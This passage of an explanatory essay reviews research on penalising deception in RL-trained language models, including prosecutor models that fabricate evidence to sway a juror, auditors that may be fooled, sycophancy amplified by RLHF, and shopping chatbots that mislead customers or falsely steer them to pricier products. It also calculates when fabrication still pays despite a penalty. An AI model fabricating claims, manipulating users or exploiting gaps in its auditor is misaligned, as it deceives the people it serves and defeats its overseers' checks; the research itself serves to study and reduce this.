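In their last experiment, Wei and colleagues removed the penalty and trained the prosecutors to tell real evidence from fabricated evidence. They used 481 examples of each of four kinds: fabrications by the starting models, real evidence, real evidence with one detail changed, and reworded real evidence. The fabrications averaged about 10 words and the real items about 33, so the altered and reworded examples kept the models from relying on length or style.

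The extra training made the prosecutors nearly perfect at recognising fabrications but hardly changed their conduct, because it rewarded only a correct "true" or "false" when someone asked about a claim. An invented confession that convinced the juror still earned the same reward as before. The penalty, by contrast, reduced misaligned tactics but did not make the models significantly better at recognising fabrications.

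The result is less conclusive for fabrication alone. The main comparison counts each tactic once per game, so a fall from six invented claims to two wouldn't show up. A developer could also use better recognition directly, by having the model check each draft and remove unsupported claims before the receiver sees it, but Wei and colleagues didn't test this.

### Who checked the auditor

The same auditor supplied the penalty and measured the results, so some of the 57% reduction could come from arguments that were still misaligned but that the auditor no longer flagged.

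The appendices contain no check by a second auditor model. The students who reviewed 30 games saw some from penalised models, and their high agreement with the auditor makes it unlikely that the prosecutors had simply learned to fool it. But those models had trained for 100 steps, not 200, and none had learned from GPT-5.4-mini's examples, so the review didn't cover the models with the largest reductions.

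Two studies of other tasks show how a second check could work. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the same answers every 20 training steps with the training judge and with a stronger judge from another model family. The gap between their scores stays constant if one judge is always stricter, so a growing gap means the model is probably learning what the training judge in particular rewards. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three frontier models and counts a criterion as met only if all three agree. Either method could run on saved arguments from the penalised prosecutors, without new training.

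### The price of a false claim

With a deduction of 0.3, a misaligned tactic raises the prosecutor's reward only if it moves the juror's belief by more than 30 percentage points. If honest arguments bring the juror from 10% to 82%, as the penalised model's did in the clothes case, an invented confession could add at most 18 points, so it would lower the reward. But if the evidence is weaker and honest arguments reach only 45%, an invented confession that brings the juror to 96% would add 51 points, a net gain of 21 after the deduction.

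The penalty is therefore least effective in weak cases, where the defendant is more likely to be innocent. It also applies only once per game to each tactic. The first fabricated claim adds a penalty of 0.3 and any others add nothing, so the average penalty for six claims is 0.05 each. Penalizing every fabricated claim would prevent this average from falling as claims are added.

Errors by the auditor weaken the deterrent further. If it flags a share d of arguments that contain a fabrication and a share f of those that don't, fabricating raises the average penalty by 0.3 × (d − f). With d at 80% and f at 10%, that is 0.21. The largest possible belief shift in this game is 0.9, so the penalty would have to exceed 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, to outweigh the gain from fabrication in every case. A penalty that large would also take about 0.13 per game from honest prosecutors through false alarms,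 and they might avoid specific claims altogether as a result.

The training algorithm can also change the effect of a penalty. GRPO measures how far each attempt's reward is from its group's average, and usually divides that difference by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose two honest attempts shift belief by 0.7 and two with fabrications shift it by 0.9. If fabrication is penalized by 0.3, the honest attempts score 0.1 higher, but if the penalty is only 0.1, they score 0.1 lower. After the division, training favors honesty in the first case as strongly as it favors fabrication in the second, and raising the penalty from 0.3 to 3 would not make it favor honesty any more strongly. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) describes this effect in safety training for models that process images, and avoids it by leaving out the division.

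### Penalties and hard limits

A developer may find it easier to set a limit on how often a model fabricates than to choose how large the penalty for fabricating should be. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how to train a model to stay within such a limit. If the limit is 5% of games and 12% contain a fabrication, the algorithm raises the penalty. Once the rate drops below 5%, it lowers the penalty.

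A limit on the average fabrication rate still allows fabrications to be concentrated in some cases. If the overall rate is 5% and all the fabrications fall in the weakest tenth of cases, half of those cases contain one. Separate limits for weak and strong cases would prevent this. A limit depends on the auditor as much as a penalty does, because training can enforce it only on the fabrications the auditor finds.

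*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) keeps the penalty fixed but applies it only to the amount by which a model exceeds the limit. To guarantee that this excess stays within the developer's tolerance, the penalty has to be at least the largest possible reward divided by that tolerance. In the courtroom game, with a maximum shift of 0.9 and a tolerance of one percentage point, the minimum penalty would be 90. In practice, the paper uses a moderate penalty, which gives a looser guarantee.

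A limit can also be relative to the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study chatbots that agree with users' false beliefs. They prove that a rule of "no more agreement than before training" is equivalent to a penalty of one particular size:

penalty = (1/β) × log(m₁/m₀), or zero if this is negative

β is the strength of the training, and it is larger when the drift penalty is weaker. m₁ is the average of exp(β × score) over the starting model's replies that agree with the user, and m₀ is the same average over the replies that correct the user.

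The formula also applies to fabrication. Suppose every honest argument shifts belief by 0.6, while nine in ten arguments containing a fabrication shift it by 0.5 and the other one in ten shifts it by 0.9.

| Strength of training (β) | Penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.28 |

In this example, fabrications make the average argument worse, so weak training reduces them even without a penalty. The stronger the training, the more it favours the rare fabrications that work very well, and the larger the penalty has to be. A penalty tested in a short, cautious run may therefore be too small for a longer or more aggressive one.

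Shapira and colleagues also measured how often such a penalty would be necessary. They had public reward models score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question in a set where the user suggested a wrong answer. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the selection formula predicts from the sign of r. They didn't test the penalty itself, and they warn that a model could learn to exploit the errors of whatever detects agreement. Limiting a behavior to its earlier level also leaves existing problems in place, such as the prosecutors' initial rate of one fabrication per game.

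The strictest limit is to discard every conversation that a judge flags. When Williams and colleagues trained a booking chatbot this way, it learned to manipulate users more subtly. They tried several versions of the filter, including a general question about harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale on which they removed any conversation rated above two, but none was clearly best. In the therapy conversations, the chatbot could still learn harmful behavior from the borderline examples that remained.

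### Feedback after the consequences

All these methods rely on an auditor to spot bad behaviour. Another approach is to collect the same kind of approval later, once the receiver knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, tested this with chatbots that advise shoppers.

Each simulated shopper needed one feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and could buy one of three products or nothing. Only the chatbot knew the products' features, so the shopper had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the shoppers and compared the service of two chatbots. In ordinary training it compared them straight after the conversation, while in hindsight training it first learned whether the product it had bought had the required feature.

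Liang and colleagues measured the result with a score they call true utility. It is 0 if the shopper buys nothing and −1 if the shopper buys a product that lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying the cheapest suitable product scores 1.

After ordinary training, Llama-2-7B had an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but average true utility of −0.71. Since only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, at least 71% of shoppers must have bought a product that lacked what they needed. After hindsight training, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. When the small model simulated the outcomes itself, true utility was still 0.12.

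Hindsight works by raising c, the chance in the earlier formula that the receiver detects a false claim. A chatbot can raise a shopper's expectations by saying that a television has 8K resolution, but it can't change what the shopper finds after buying the television. The loss from being caught also comes early enough to count in the training score.

The advantage carried over to people. Liang and colleagues had 200 participants shop with one of two versions of Llama-3-8B across ten scenarios.

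| | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Participants who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

Before they learned the outcome, participants were about equally satisfied with both chatbots, so a developer who relied on immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The study used only ten scenarios and prewritten replies, and nobody received a real product. But the difference was large, and the hindsight version consistently did better across the scenarios.

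The model with hindsight training also did somewhat better outside shopping. On a set of tests for invented information, it scored an average of 50%, compared with 44% for the original Llama-3-8B and 43% for the version with ordinary training.

The method's main weakness is that shoppers find out only about the product they bought. In one example, a shopper wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two of the three dishwashers had them, at $770 and $950. The hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model met the requirement. Its racks were adjustable, so the shopper had no reason to complain and never learned of the cheaper one. Liang and colleagues describe this as withholding information, though the chatbot's statement was also false. They also tested a version that reveals the features of all three products, which would expose this kind of error.

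Hindsight feedback therefore makes a chatbot more accurate about whatever the receiver later discovers, and fairer to the receiver, because the chatbot is no longer rewarded for a sale that the customer will regret. It makes the chatbot fairer to the evidence only to the extent that omissions are later discovered. Hindsight feedback is also much easier to apply to the purchase of a dishwasher than to a vote or a verdict. A voter may wait years for the effects of a policy and then disagree with others about what caused them, and a juror may never find out whether the defendant was guilty. Simulating the outcomes of these decisions would require assuming an answer to the question that the two sides dispute.
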